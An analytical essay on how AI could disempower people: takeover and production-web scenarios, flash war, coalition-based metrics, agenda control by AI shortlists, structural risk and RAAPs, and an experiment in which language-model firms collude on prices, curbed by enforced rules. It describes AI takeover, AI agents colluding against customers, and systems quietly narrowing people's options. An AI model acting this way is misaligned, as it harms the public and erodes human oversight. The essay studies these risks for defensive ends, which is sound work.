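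Taken literally, the definition would still leave out the people who own the firms, even as the air runs out. Someone who is "unable to command resources or influence outcomes" can normally do neither, but a board in the strict production web commands mines, factories and robots until the end, even though it can't stop the industry. The word "meaningfully" solves this if command of resources counts only when people can use it to secure what matters most to them, such as their own survival. On that reading, the board members become disempowered once no agreement they could realistically reach would save them, and people who own nothing reach that point sooner.

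### The five cases

| Case | Have people lost the power to influence outcomes? | Is the loss hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes | Yes |
| Production web, strict version | Yes, by the end | Yes, by the end |
| Flash war | Not before it kills them | Death is irreversible |
| Prosperous delegation | No, though many measures would suggest it | No |
| Ruling group | Most people have, but the rulers have not | Yes, if nobody can remove the rulers |

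The flash war is the clearest case that the concept of disempowerment misses. The day before the war, both governments are in charge. They chose automatic retaliation and could still cancel it, so a survey of who holds power would show nothing unusual.

If death counts as disempowerment because the dead can't influence anything, then an asteroid that killed everyone would also be a case of disempowerment. Carlsmith lists widespread destruction, even extinction, among the ways AI systems could disempower people, but used this way the word would add nothing to "extinction". It would also draw attention away from the cause of the flash war, which is a policy that people adopted while they had plenty of power.

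### Whether people could take the decisions back

In both prosperous delegation and relative disempowerment, the economy grows, people live well and machines make most of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment would still be an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources to its own ends. In prosperous delegation, people have that ability but seldom use it. A statistic such as the share of decisions made by AI would be the same in both cases.

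*Who's in Charge?*, the study of how people use language models, draws a related distinction for individuals. It points out that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and that people who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost little if they have satellite navigation. The example also suggests checking whether the replacement can be relied on, since the lost skill would matter a great deal if the satellites failed and nobody could repair them.

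Reversibility therefore has to be part of the concept if it is to describe a catastrophe. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover lost power:

- AI systems in control would have to decide to give it back.
- People might no longer have the skills to use it.
- Removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complex.

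An obedient system gives up a task when its operator tells it to, so citizens who want the task back have to persuade the operator. That may be easy in a democracy that runs its own systems but hopeless under a dictator.

The second reason may be more serious than it first appears. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which accurate AI gives individuals less reason to learn things for themselves. Because their learning also maintains the community's shared knowledge, that knowledge declines when they learn less. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit, and there can be a tipping point. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that any community is near such a point.

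The third reason depends on how people would make the change. Suppose a country needs two years to train enough people to distribute its food, but its stores would last only two months. It could not safely switch off its AI systems before people were ready to take over. But obedient systems could keep working while they trained their human replacements, and hand over one district at a time. This would be slow and expensive, but possible unless pressure from rivals left too little time.

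*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess in advance whether they could restore human decision-making. To restore it, they would need to have kept knowledge of how the institution works, procedures for deciding things together, and people with the right expertise. A rehearsal would be better evidence of this than a written plan. For example, a hospital could have its staff run one ward without its AI software for a week and record what they could no longer do.

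Adding reversibility to the concept of disempowerment brings it close to losing control of the whole. The two still differ when a ruling group of a few people controls every system and everyone else has lost their power.

### What to compare it with

Most people already have little influence over large decisions. According to *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, 2.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people (about 28%) lived in democracies in 2024, down from 3.9 billion of 7.5 billion (52%) in 2016. If disempowerment means lacking a democratic vote, almost three-quarters of humanity is already disempowered, and the number rose sharply before AI ran any government. These counts depend on how democracy is defined, since reclassifying a single country the size of India changes them by more than a billion people.

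Even in a democracy, one person's vote hardly ever decides anything. If ten million other people chose between two candidates by tossing a coin, the chance of an exact tie would be about √(2/(π × 10,000,000)), or 1 in 4,000. If each of them had a 51% chance of voting for one candidate, the chance of a tie would be practically zero. A measure of individual influence would therefore barely change if the election became meaningless. Voters would lose the power they have together, so a measure of disempowerment has to be collective.

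One could instead take the present as the baseline and record only changes. This avoids having to decide how much influence people ought to have, but it can miss serious losses. A farmer under a dictatorship may have no vote, but he has some protection because the ruler needs his harvest. If machines replace his labour, he loses that protection even though his legal rights stay the same. The baseline has to include this implicit influence as well as votes and purchases.

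The concept of disempowerment also has to allow for gains in agency. Boudreaux told RAND that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations that he never expected to be able to make. Millions of people could have the same experience while the public as a whole decides less and less. A single number combining the two effects would be hard to interpret, because being able to build better apps doesn't make up for elections becoming meaningless.

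Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no external reference point for much of what they want to measure. The best that seems possible is to track changes from today, separately for different groups and kinds of influence, and to report the starting level beside each change. Including the starting level would at least keep a country where nobody ever had a vote from being counted as a success because nothing had changed.

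### Who counts as humanity

Suppose 1,000 people, about 0.00001% of the population, rule the world through obedient AI. Humanity has lost its power if "humanity" means nearly all human beings, but not if it means the species as a whole, since everyone who gives orders is human.

The literature uses "disempowerment" in both senses. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the disempowerment of nearly all people, but only by misaligned systems. Kulveit and colleagues mention the risk of AI concentrating power in a small group, but present the transfer of power to AI systems as a further possibility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) includes both under "collective disempowerment", which can happen because a few people gain power or because power moves away from people entirely.

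It also describes a less obvious form of concentration. If a few companies and models dominate the market, a handful of design choices could in effect settle matters that millions of people used to decide separately. For example, a million households might each have an obedient financial adviser running on the same model. Each household could overrule its adviser, but few would, so the model's default level of risk would affect a million decisions. The developer would gain a great deal of influence, perhaps without wanting it.

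*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* argues that power held by AI may be worse than power held by people, because AI systems may face little democratic oversight and their reasons may be harder to understand. This compares AI with an accountable politician, such as a president whom voters can remove for taking too many risks. The subjects of the ruling group couldn't vote their rulers out either, and even a clear explanation of the rulers' reasons would do little for people who could not refuse their decisions.

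A statement about disempowerment should therefore name the people concerned and the decisions they can no longer affect. One can check, for example, the claim that most citizens can no longer influence the police. "Humanity is disempowered" could mean that a few people rule or that nobody does, and these problems need different remedies. If a few people rule, others have to take power from them, but if nobody does, even the nominal rulers need a way to act together.

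### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to make such statements more exact. In their model, a coalition is decisive if its members, when they agree, can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways AI can reduce people's collective power. People can lose their place in decisions, AI systems can join the groups that decide, and AI systems can control which options reach the people who choose.

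Consider a committee of five that decides by majority vote, so any three members can settle a question. If AI systems replace the human members one at a time, the ten possible groups of three change as follows:

| Human members | AI members | All-human groups of three | Mixed groups | All-AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
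| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With three humans left, people can still decide everything, but only if all three agree. With two left, they can't decide anything without an AI member's vote. The minimal coalition has three members throughout, so this change is visible only in its composition.

It is also disempowerment when people leave the committee and nobody replaces them. If the committee shrinks from five people to three and then to one, the size of the minimal coalition falls from three to two to one, while its composition stays entirely human. No AI system has a vote, but the software may have made the other members seem unnecessary.

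Moon and Boudreaux also describe a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If "all choices" includes changes to the rules, nobody outside that coalition can regain a vote unless its members agree. But this condition doesn't show that people have lost anything to AI unless we also know who the members are. A human dictator satisfies it, and so does a committee that can act only by unanimous vote, because its only decisive coalition is the whole committee.

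Obedience complicates the count further. If the three AI members of a five-member committee all obey one owner, that person decides everything, even though AI appears to rule. If each AI member instead votes as an absent human member instructs it, the five people have lost nothing. For obedient systems, an analyst should therefore count each AI vote as its operator's. The ruling group would then appear as a very small human coalition. In the strict production web, each firm's decisive coalition would be its human board, and the count would have to cover the whole industry to reveal the problem.

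For decisions with high stakes, Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, but presence may not be enough. Suppose the committee has two humans and three AI members, and now needs four votes to act. Every group of four includes at least one human, so the AI members can never act alone. But the two humans need two AI votes to do anything, including stopping a process that is already running. Together they can veto new decisions, but that is little use when the danger comes from factories that keep running by default. People then need enough votes to order a halt.

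### A free vote on a shortlist

AI can also affect a decision without having a vote. Suppose that 100 residents must choose what to do with an empty school. They could turn it into a library, housing or offices. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Library | Housing | Offices |
| 25 | Library | Offices | Housing |
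| 30 | Offices | Housing | Library |
| 10 | Housing | Offices | Library |

Sixty of the 100 residents want the library most. It would beat either alternative by 60 votes to 40.

The council asks an AI system for a shortlist, and the system offers only housing and offices. Everyone votes freely, and the council counts the votes honestly. Offices win by 55 to 45, with votes from the 30 residents whose first choice is offices and 25 others who prefer offices to housing. Yet 60 of the town's 100 residents consider offices worse than the library, which the system left off the shortlist.

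The coalition count shows what went wrong only when applied to all three options. Between housing and offices, any 51 residents are decisive, and all of them are human. No coalition of residents is decisive for the library, since even all 100 together could not choose it on this ballot.

Moon and Boudreaux's list of mechanisms includes AI systems that shape which alternatives reach people "to consolidate power in unintended ways". The example doesn't need a system that seeks power, though that wording comes close to describing one. The council might have told its system to exclude projects that make no money, in which case the system obeyed. The residents lose the library either way, so an audit should count the missing option and leave the motive to a separate investigation.

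People controlled agendas long before AI did. A committee chair or party leader can leave out a popular proposal, and so can an AI company that consults the public. As Tech Policy Press argues, a company that accepts democratic input still decides where it is welcome, so the public doesn't have democratic control. The shortlist should be compared with the process it replaced. If the mayor used to leave out the library, the AI system has not taken away anything the residents had.

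AI may make the omission harder to notice. Boudreaux told RAND that agenda control would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. The library's omission would be easier to notice, since 60 residents already want one. Omissions are more likely to go unnoticed in technical decisions, such as the choice among thousands of designs for an electricity grid, because few people could name an alternative.

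As a simple protection, the council could let any ten residents add an option. Someone would propose the library, and it would win. The council could also record how often an added option beats everything on the shortlist. If this never happened, either the shortlists were good or people had stopped thinking of alternatives. To tell which, the council would occasionally have to ask outside experts to draw up a list without seeing the system's.

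### Other indicators

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions an AI system handles. He stresses trends in these measures because each step may be reasonable by itself, even if thousands of them together leave nobody deciding anything.

If officials override 100 of 1,000 recommendations in one year and only 20 of 1,000 a few years later, the software may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. Their department could find out by planting 50 recommendations that it knows to be bad. If the officials reject 48 of them, they are still deciding, but if they reject only ten, they mostly approve whatever they see.

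Measuring decision time could reveal a danger that the definition of disempowerment misses. If two countries allowed themselves only seconds to respond to a reported attack, people would still have the power to change that policy, so they would not count as disempowered. But a regulator who tracked decision time would know, long before any flash war, that the countries had left themselves no time to correct a mistake.

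Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures for the economy, culture and politics. These include AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; the amount that AI systems spend without supervision; the proportion of popular content that people create; and the complexity of legislation. Most of these measure delegation, so they would also be high in a society that delegated to AI and prospered. Legislative complexity has a further weakness, because legislators wrote laws that few citizens could follow long before AI existed.

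Nobody appears to have combined these ideas into a tested measure. Moon and Boudreaux offer a formal framework, and Boudreaux said in June 2026 that they were still developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. Counting coalitions is straightforward for a committee with written rules but will be much harder for a market, where thousands of firms influence a price without voting.

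### Disempowerment in individual conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS, uses "disempowerment" in a narrower sense. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense if they see clearly and act on their own values within their circumstances.

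The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They couldn't observe people's real values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when an assistant confirms a delusion or a user hands it a moral decision. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest.

The most common severe form was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which Anthropic estimates at about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

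The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The ratings deserve some caution because the test of their accuracy was lenient. Over 95% were within one level of a human rating on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, but a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers also found signs of an increase over the previous year in conversations that users had chosen to rate. They could not establish why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

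*Who's in Charge?* makes clear that none of this measures disempowerment in Kulveit's sense. Kulveit and colleagues describe something more permanent and structural, in which people have fewer ways to influence society. The two can occur separately. A citizen in the last years of the production web might understand her position perfectly and act on her values every day, yet be unable to change anything. A user whose assistant confirms his belief that spies are following him may live in a well-run democracy. The study's rates, whether low or high, are therefore no evidence of whether society as a whole is keeping its influence.

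### What engineers can do with the concept

In the conversation study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In a separate test, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer. A developer that trains on users' immediate approval may therefore encourage disempowering answers. It could also train on feedback collected from the same users weeks later.

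Disempowerment of a whole society is much harder to act on because it has many possible causes. Citizens could lose influence over their government because of a coup, a misaligned system, a tax base that no longer depends on wages, or a badly chosen shortlist. Retraining a model would help with only some of these.

Governments find it useful to measure unemployment even though a rising rate doesn't show whether the cause is a recession, a new machine or a change in the law. Officials who see the rate rise know to look for a cause. Disempowerment could serve the same purpose, but nobody can yet measure it as reliably.

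The proposed remedies are also mostly policy rather than engineering. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight for critical decisions, limits on the assets AI systems can own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because each means giving up some of the benefits of AI, which firms or countries will be tempted to keep. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

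Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to test whether AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions or narrow the options those people see. Engineers could act on some of the results, for instance by making a system list what it excluded and why. But researchers can't test the model alone, because the effect of its output depends on what people are allowed to do with it. If a system leaves the library off a two-item shortlist, for example, residents lose that option only if they can't add a third item.

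## Structural risk and other concepts that describe the process

The flash war is dangerous because of the relationship between the two countries, each of which threatens to annihilate the other. Neither misalignment nor disempowerment describes this danger.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea of structural risk for cases like this. At the time, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories concern the last step before the harm, while structural risk concerns the earlier incentives and relations that can push even competent, well-meaning people into dangerous choices.

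Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this contributed to a war that few of them wanted. If that is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

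AI can change a structure in the same way. If better sensors and data processing let one country find another's missile submarines, the second country may fear losing its ability to strike back and therefore strike first in a crisis. AI would be a partial cause of the resulting war even if no AI system fought in it.

Structural pressures also affect how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash. It had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Better vision software would not have removed either pressure.

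One can test whether a risk is structural by imagining a change in a single actor's behaviour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same, and they compare these situations to an avalanche. Suppose 1,000 hikers cross a slope and each has a 0.1% chance of setting off an avalanche. The chance of an avalanche is about 63%, and it falls by less than 0.04 percentage points if one hiker stays at home. If the authorities move the path to gentler ground, so that each hiker's chance drops to 0.01%, the total falls below 10%.

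### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch wanted to draw more attention to the processes that keep such a danger going. His everyday example of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agnostic about which agent does what because the people in front choose the route, but walkers may change places on the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind. Critch thinks that correcting or shutting down one AI company would not be enough, and could likewise be harder than changing the conditions all of them work under.

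He argues for applying this to the economy by comparing three versions of the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In version 1a, software replaces managers first and engineers later. Version 1b reverses the order. Firms adopt coding assistants, engineers automate their own work, and some companies use the assistants to build negotiating software. Then a firm in the web develops software that decides what to build next and instructs the coding assistants.

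Version 1c keeps the order of 1a, but some banks automate to keep up and regulators demand more reports. People lose control in all three versions.

Critch attributes the shared ending to the competitive pressure to produce that is present in every version. The ending doesn't depend on whether managers' or engineers' jobs are automated first, as long as both eventually are, or on who outpaces the banks and regulators, as long as somebody does.

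He describes this pressure as a control loop. A thermostat is a simple control loop that turns on the heating when a room cools and brings the temperature back up. In the production web, a firm that slows down loses business until it speeds up or closes, and a country with strict rules loses firms until it relaxes them. Someone who has identified the loop can predict the general direction of events without knowing the details.

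The catastrophe therefore has two explanations. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents together destroyed humanity, and each played a significant part but none was the main cause. In the agent-agnostic explanation, pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded people from control and eventually drove them extinct. Critch regards these explanations as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

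### Sorting harms by accountability

Critch and Russell use a decision tree to sort harms by accountability. It produces six types:

1. *Diffusion of responsibility:* no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology.
2. *Bigger than expected:* one group is accountable, but it expected no major effect on society.
3. *Worse than expected:* the group expected a major effect but no substantial risk.
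4. *Wilful indifference:* the group anticipated harm and went ahead without intending any.
5. *Criminal weaponisation:* the group intended harm and was not acting for a state.
6. *State weaponisation:* the group intended harm and was acting for a state.

The production web is their larger example of the first type. A smaller one is a public algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some rejected applicants turn to theft, and police use the same predictions to decide whom to investigate. The arrests then make the predictions look accurate. An employer who stopped using the algorithm would help a few applicants but not end the cycle.

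The tree covers every case because anything without a unified creator goes into the first type. But it puts those cases there before any question about what the people involved knew. In the strict production web, the boards receive honest warnings and carry on. If their advisers had honestly failed to foresee the danger, the case would still belong to the first type, although the boards' conduct would be very different.

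### Harms that add up

Jedlička's critique of gradual scenarios was partly aimed at Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes abrupt, large-scale disaster, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

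Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated evidence has ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. A healthier society might have coped, but in this one markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

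A calculation with invented numbers shows how harms that are manageable separately can become dangerous together. Suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage a year, and five kinds of AI harm each cause 3 units a year. The society could repair all the damage from any three of them, but all five cause 15, so unrepaired damage grows by 5 a year. If the society collapses when damage reaches 100, it could survive a sudden shock of 60 at first, but not after eight years. Eliminating one of the five harms would delay that point to 20 years, and eliminating two would keep unrepaired damage from building up.

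Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's societies are much more closely connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This explains why a collapse could spread worldwide, but her definition requires that the survivors could never rebuild, and her reply doesn't show that.

The concept only partly fits the production web. Small losses do add up there, but Kasirzadeh is concerned with systems that become fragile, and the production web is so robust that people can't stop it. It needs no cyberattack or other trigger, and its economy could keep growing while people run out of water.

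### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what the agents are trying to do. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. In collusion, agents cooperate where other people need them to compete. Hammond and colleagues note that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge.

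The experiments described earlier fit these categories fairly well. The sepsis teams shared a goal but left nobody responsible for the whole program, so their failure was miscoordination. The four electricity producers each looked after their own supply and drained the common reserve, which was conflict. The pricing agents kept prices high at their customers' expense, as colluding firms do. Better cooperation would have helped in the first two experiments, but cooperation was the problem in the third, so a developer can't make groups of agents safe simply by making them more cooperative.

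Hammond and colleagues add seven factors that can make these failures more likely: private information, the effects of networks, selection pressures, unstable feedback, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and new security weaknesses. These factors are more useful than the three categories for finding a remedy. "Conflict" covers both a price war and a nuclear war, but a lack of trust between governments needs a different remedy from a misleading sensor.

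### The flash war and the other cases

In both versions of the flash war, the process is mutual deterrence. Critch says that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call this a structural risk, because the countries distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. Putting a person in the loop may not help. In the version with people between the detectors and the weapons, those people are under orders to retaliate, so they carry out the same step as the software.

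However, the flash war doesn't pass the one-actor test as clearly as an avalanche does. Suppose each of the two countries has a detector with a 1% chance a year of raising a false alarm, and any false alarm starts the war. The yearly risk of war is then about 2%. If Country A alone gives up automatic retaliation, the risk falls to 1%, so one government can halve it. With nine such countries, one withdrawal would reduce the risk only from 8.6% to 7.7%.

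Country A may still refuse, because it fears that Country B would then be less afraid to attack. If that fear is justified, withdrawing could increase the total risk. The structure therefore explains why neither government changes its policy, even though a change by one of them could make a large difference. Anyone who calls a risk structural should specify whether they mean that one actor's choice has little effect or that each actor has strong reasons not to make the safer choice.

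The flash war could fall into several categories of the accountability tree. If the technology is Country A's detector, one government is accountable and knew the danger. Because that government threatened to kill people but hoped never to do so, the war could count as either wilful indifference or state weaponisation. If the technology is the two countries' systems together, nobody is accountable for the whole, and the war falls under diffusion of responsibility.

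| Case | Structural risk | RAAP | Accountability type | Accumulative risk | Failure among agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Only in why people deployed the system | Only if rivals would have deployed a similar one | 2, 3 or 4 | No | No, with a single system |
| Production web, strict version | Yes | Yes | 1 | Partly | Conflict |
| Flash war | Yes | Yes | 1, 4 or 6 | No | Conflict |
| Prosperous delegation | No harm to explain | Possibly, but harmless | None | No | No |
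| Ruling group | Partly | Only if another group would have seized power instead | 5 or 6 | No | No |

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the gradual build-up of nuclear weapons, so the years before a flash war might fit her account. But the war kills everyone in a single event, and it could happen between two otherwise healthy societies.

Prosperous delegation shows that identifying a RAAP isn't enough to predict a catastrophe. Competition may drive firms to automate in that world just as it does in the production web, and Critch says that not all RAAPs are bad. To predict a catastrophe, one also has to know whether people can still stop or redirect the process.

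In the case of the ruling group, these concepts explain the opportunity to seize power better than the seizure itself. AI changes the structure of politics when rulers no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order. But somebody still decides to seize power, and if only one group is able to, stopping that group removes most of the danger.

### Whether every harm is structural

Almost any harm has some structural cause. A burglar may be poor, and a tired surgeon may work for an underfunded hospital. If such a cause is enough to make a risk "structural", the term applies to almost every risk and can't distinguish one kind from another.

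*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, accepts much of this. It treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how important incentives are in a particular case, or how much changing them would reduce the risk compared with other measures.

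The post lists Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* among risks with structural causes, because competition pushes people to hand over control. Christiano insisted that every machine in his story is misaligned. Both descriptions can be right, since people deploy the machines because of competition, and the machines then act as they do because they are misaligned.

Treating structure as a matter of degree answers the objection, but it also makes the concept less useful for classification. In the avalanche example, moving the path cuts the risk by more than 50 percentage points and removing a hiker does almost nothing, so it is reasonable to call that risk mainly structural. With two nuclear powers, the corresponding effects are much closer in size. Calling a risk structural tells readers very little unless the analyst makes this comparison.

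### Who is to blame

Another worry is that blaming a process excuses the people responsible. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people can call something an accident and still blame someone for it, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" sounds much more as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong.

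A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a better scale from law. People may intend a harm, know it will be a side effect, know it might happen, fail to see a risk they should have seen, or have no way of knowing about it. Any of these can occur under strong competitive pressure.

The scale separates cases that the accountability tree groups together. A board that hears an honest warning and orders its system to continue is at least reckless. A board whose advisers made an honest mistake may be negligent or merely unlucky. Governments that set up automatic retaliation know that detectors sometimes fail, so a false alarm would hardly be an innocent accident.

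Competitive pressure excuses some choices more than others. A board can fairly say that its firm would have closed if it had been the only one to keep slow human review. The board can't use that excuse for lobbying against a law that would have required every firm to keep human review.

Holding people responsible can also change the structure. In the ten-firm game, a firm that drops its review gains 2.5 and does a total of 4.5 in damage to the other nine. If a court made the firm pay for that damage, dropping the review would leave it 2 worse off, so it would keep the review. This works only if the court can trace the damage to the firm, which becomes difficult when thousands of firms each contribute a little.

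### Showing that a control loop exists

Critch's three stories explain the idea of a RAAP well, but they are weak evidence that the economy contains one. He chose the same ending for all three, so a reader who doubts that competition would overcome banks and governments in version 1a has no new reason to believe it in version 1c.

One reviewer of Critch's post considered it among the most important writing on AI catastrophe but found some of its assumptions unconvincing. The post's stories assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, but the reviewer argued that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against companies that automate. Another reviewer thought the biggest problems did involve faulty agents and called the post a distraction from those problems.

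Even if a loop exists, it may be too weak to produce the predicted outcome. Suppose that competition removes half of a firm's remaining human reviewers each year, while customers and regulators make the firm add 20. With h reviewers this year, it will have

h′ = 0.5h + 20

next year. A firm that starts with 100 will have 70, then 55, and will eventually settle at 40. Someone who measured only the first two years could truthfully report strong pressure towards automation and wrongly conclude that the number would reach zero.

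To support Critch's claim, researchers would need to find firms that kept human review for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a court order. They could then see how much business those firms lost, whether they later gave up the review, and whether any pressure favoured keeping it. The German petrol stations provide a little evidence of this sort. Pricing software could raise their margins, but only about a fifth showed signs of using it. Others may have adopted it later or without visible signs. Even so, the software spread more slowly than in Critch's story, where profitable software spreads quickly through nearly every industry.

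Jedlička adds that boards' beliefs about their rivals could become what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Merton's example, customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, boards that expect their rivals to drop human review whatever happens could all drop their own, making the expectation come true. Describing automation as an unstoppable process could therefore strengthen it, while credible evidence that rivals are holding back could weaken it.

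These objections leave Critch's method largely intact. Looking for a loop is a sensible way to study a group of firms, and the ten-firm game shows how such a loop could work. But nobody seems to have made the measurements needed to support the claim that a loop will carry the whole economy past the point of no return.

### Changing the agents or changing the pressure

Critch's two explanations suggest different remedies. The agent-focused remedy is for developers to give every agent a strong enough preference against people losing control or dying out. The agent-agnostic remedy is for governments and firms to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but he admits that researchers still have to work out what level of pressure is tolerable in each industry.

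For the flash war, the first approach includes building better detectors. If both countries cut false alarms by 90%, the yearly risk in the example would fall from 2% to 0.2%. The second might be an agreement to wait an hour before retaliating. If people used the hour to catch nine false alarms in ten, the risk would also fall to 0.2%. Together, the two measures would reduce it to 0.02% if the remaining false alarms were no harder to catch. But governments with better detectors might trust them more and allow even less time for a decision.

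For the production web, Critch and Russell recommend regulating algorithms roughly as governments regulate food and drugs. Traces of lead in food cause noticeable harm only after years of meals, and an individual eater can't detect the cause. Since audits of individual companies could miss a danger that the companies create together, Critch and Russell also want one or more institutions to monitor algorithms worldwide. This monitoring would include assessing whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy.

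Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share data about how harms combine, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. This arrangement seems easier to build from existing regulators than a single world body. But monitoring only reveals problems, so somebody must also have the power to act on them.

### A test of enforced rules

Two related papers from January 2026 propose putting that power into the environment where agents trade. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should ask which environments make following the rules an agent's best choice. The proposal builds on Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety", which assumes that general intelligence may emerge from many specialised agents working together. DeepMind's framework calls for markets with suitable incentives, identities that agents can't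 forge and records that nobody can secretly alter.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, the companion paper, tested a version of the idea. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods. The experiment followed an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms together produced Q units of a good, its price was

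P = 100 − Q/2

When each firm does the best it can against the other, the cheaper producer of a good makes about 47 units, its rival makes about 27, and the price is about 63. If they divide the market and each makes only the good it can produce more cheaply, the most profitable output is 60 units of each good, and the price is 70. Each firm's profit then rises from about 1,444 to 1,800 a round.

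Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules. In the first, the agents simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion. In the third, software enforced a public rulebook, which the researchers call a governance graph. One program checked the firms' published quantities, prices and market shares for signs that they had divided the market. A second program could warn a firm, fine it and finally suspend it, but only as the rulebook allowed, and it recorded every step. Firms could also return to good standing. The software never changed an agent's decision directly.

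Such a system should deter a self-interested firm if

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the profit from colluding. With a gain of 356 and a one-in-four chance of a penalty, S would have to be at least about 1,420.

The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six combinations. They graded each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion. The average grade fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with enforcement, and severe cases fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

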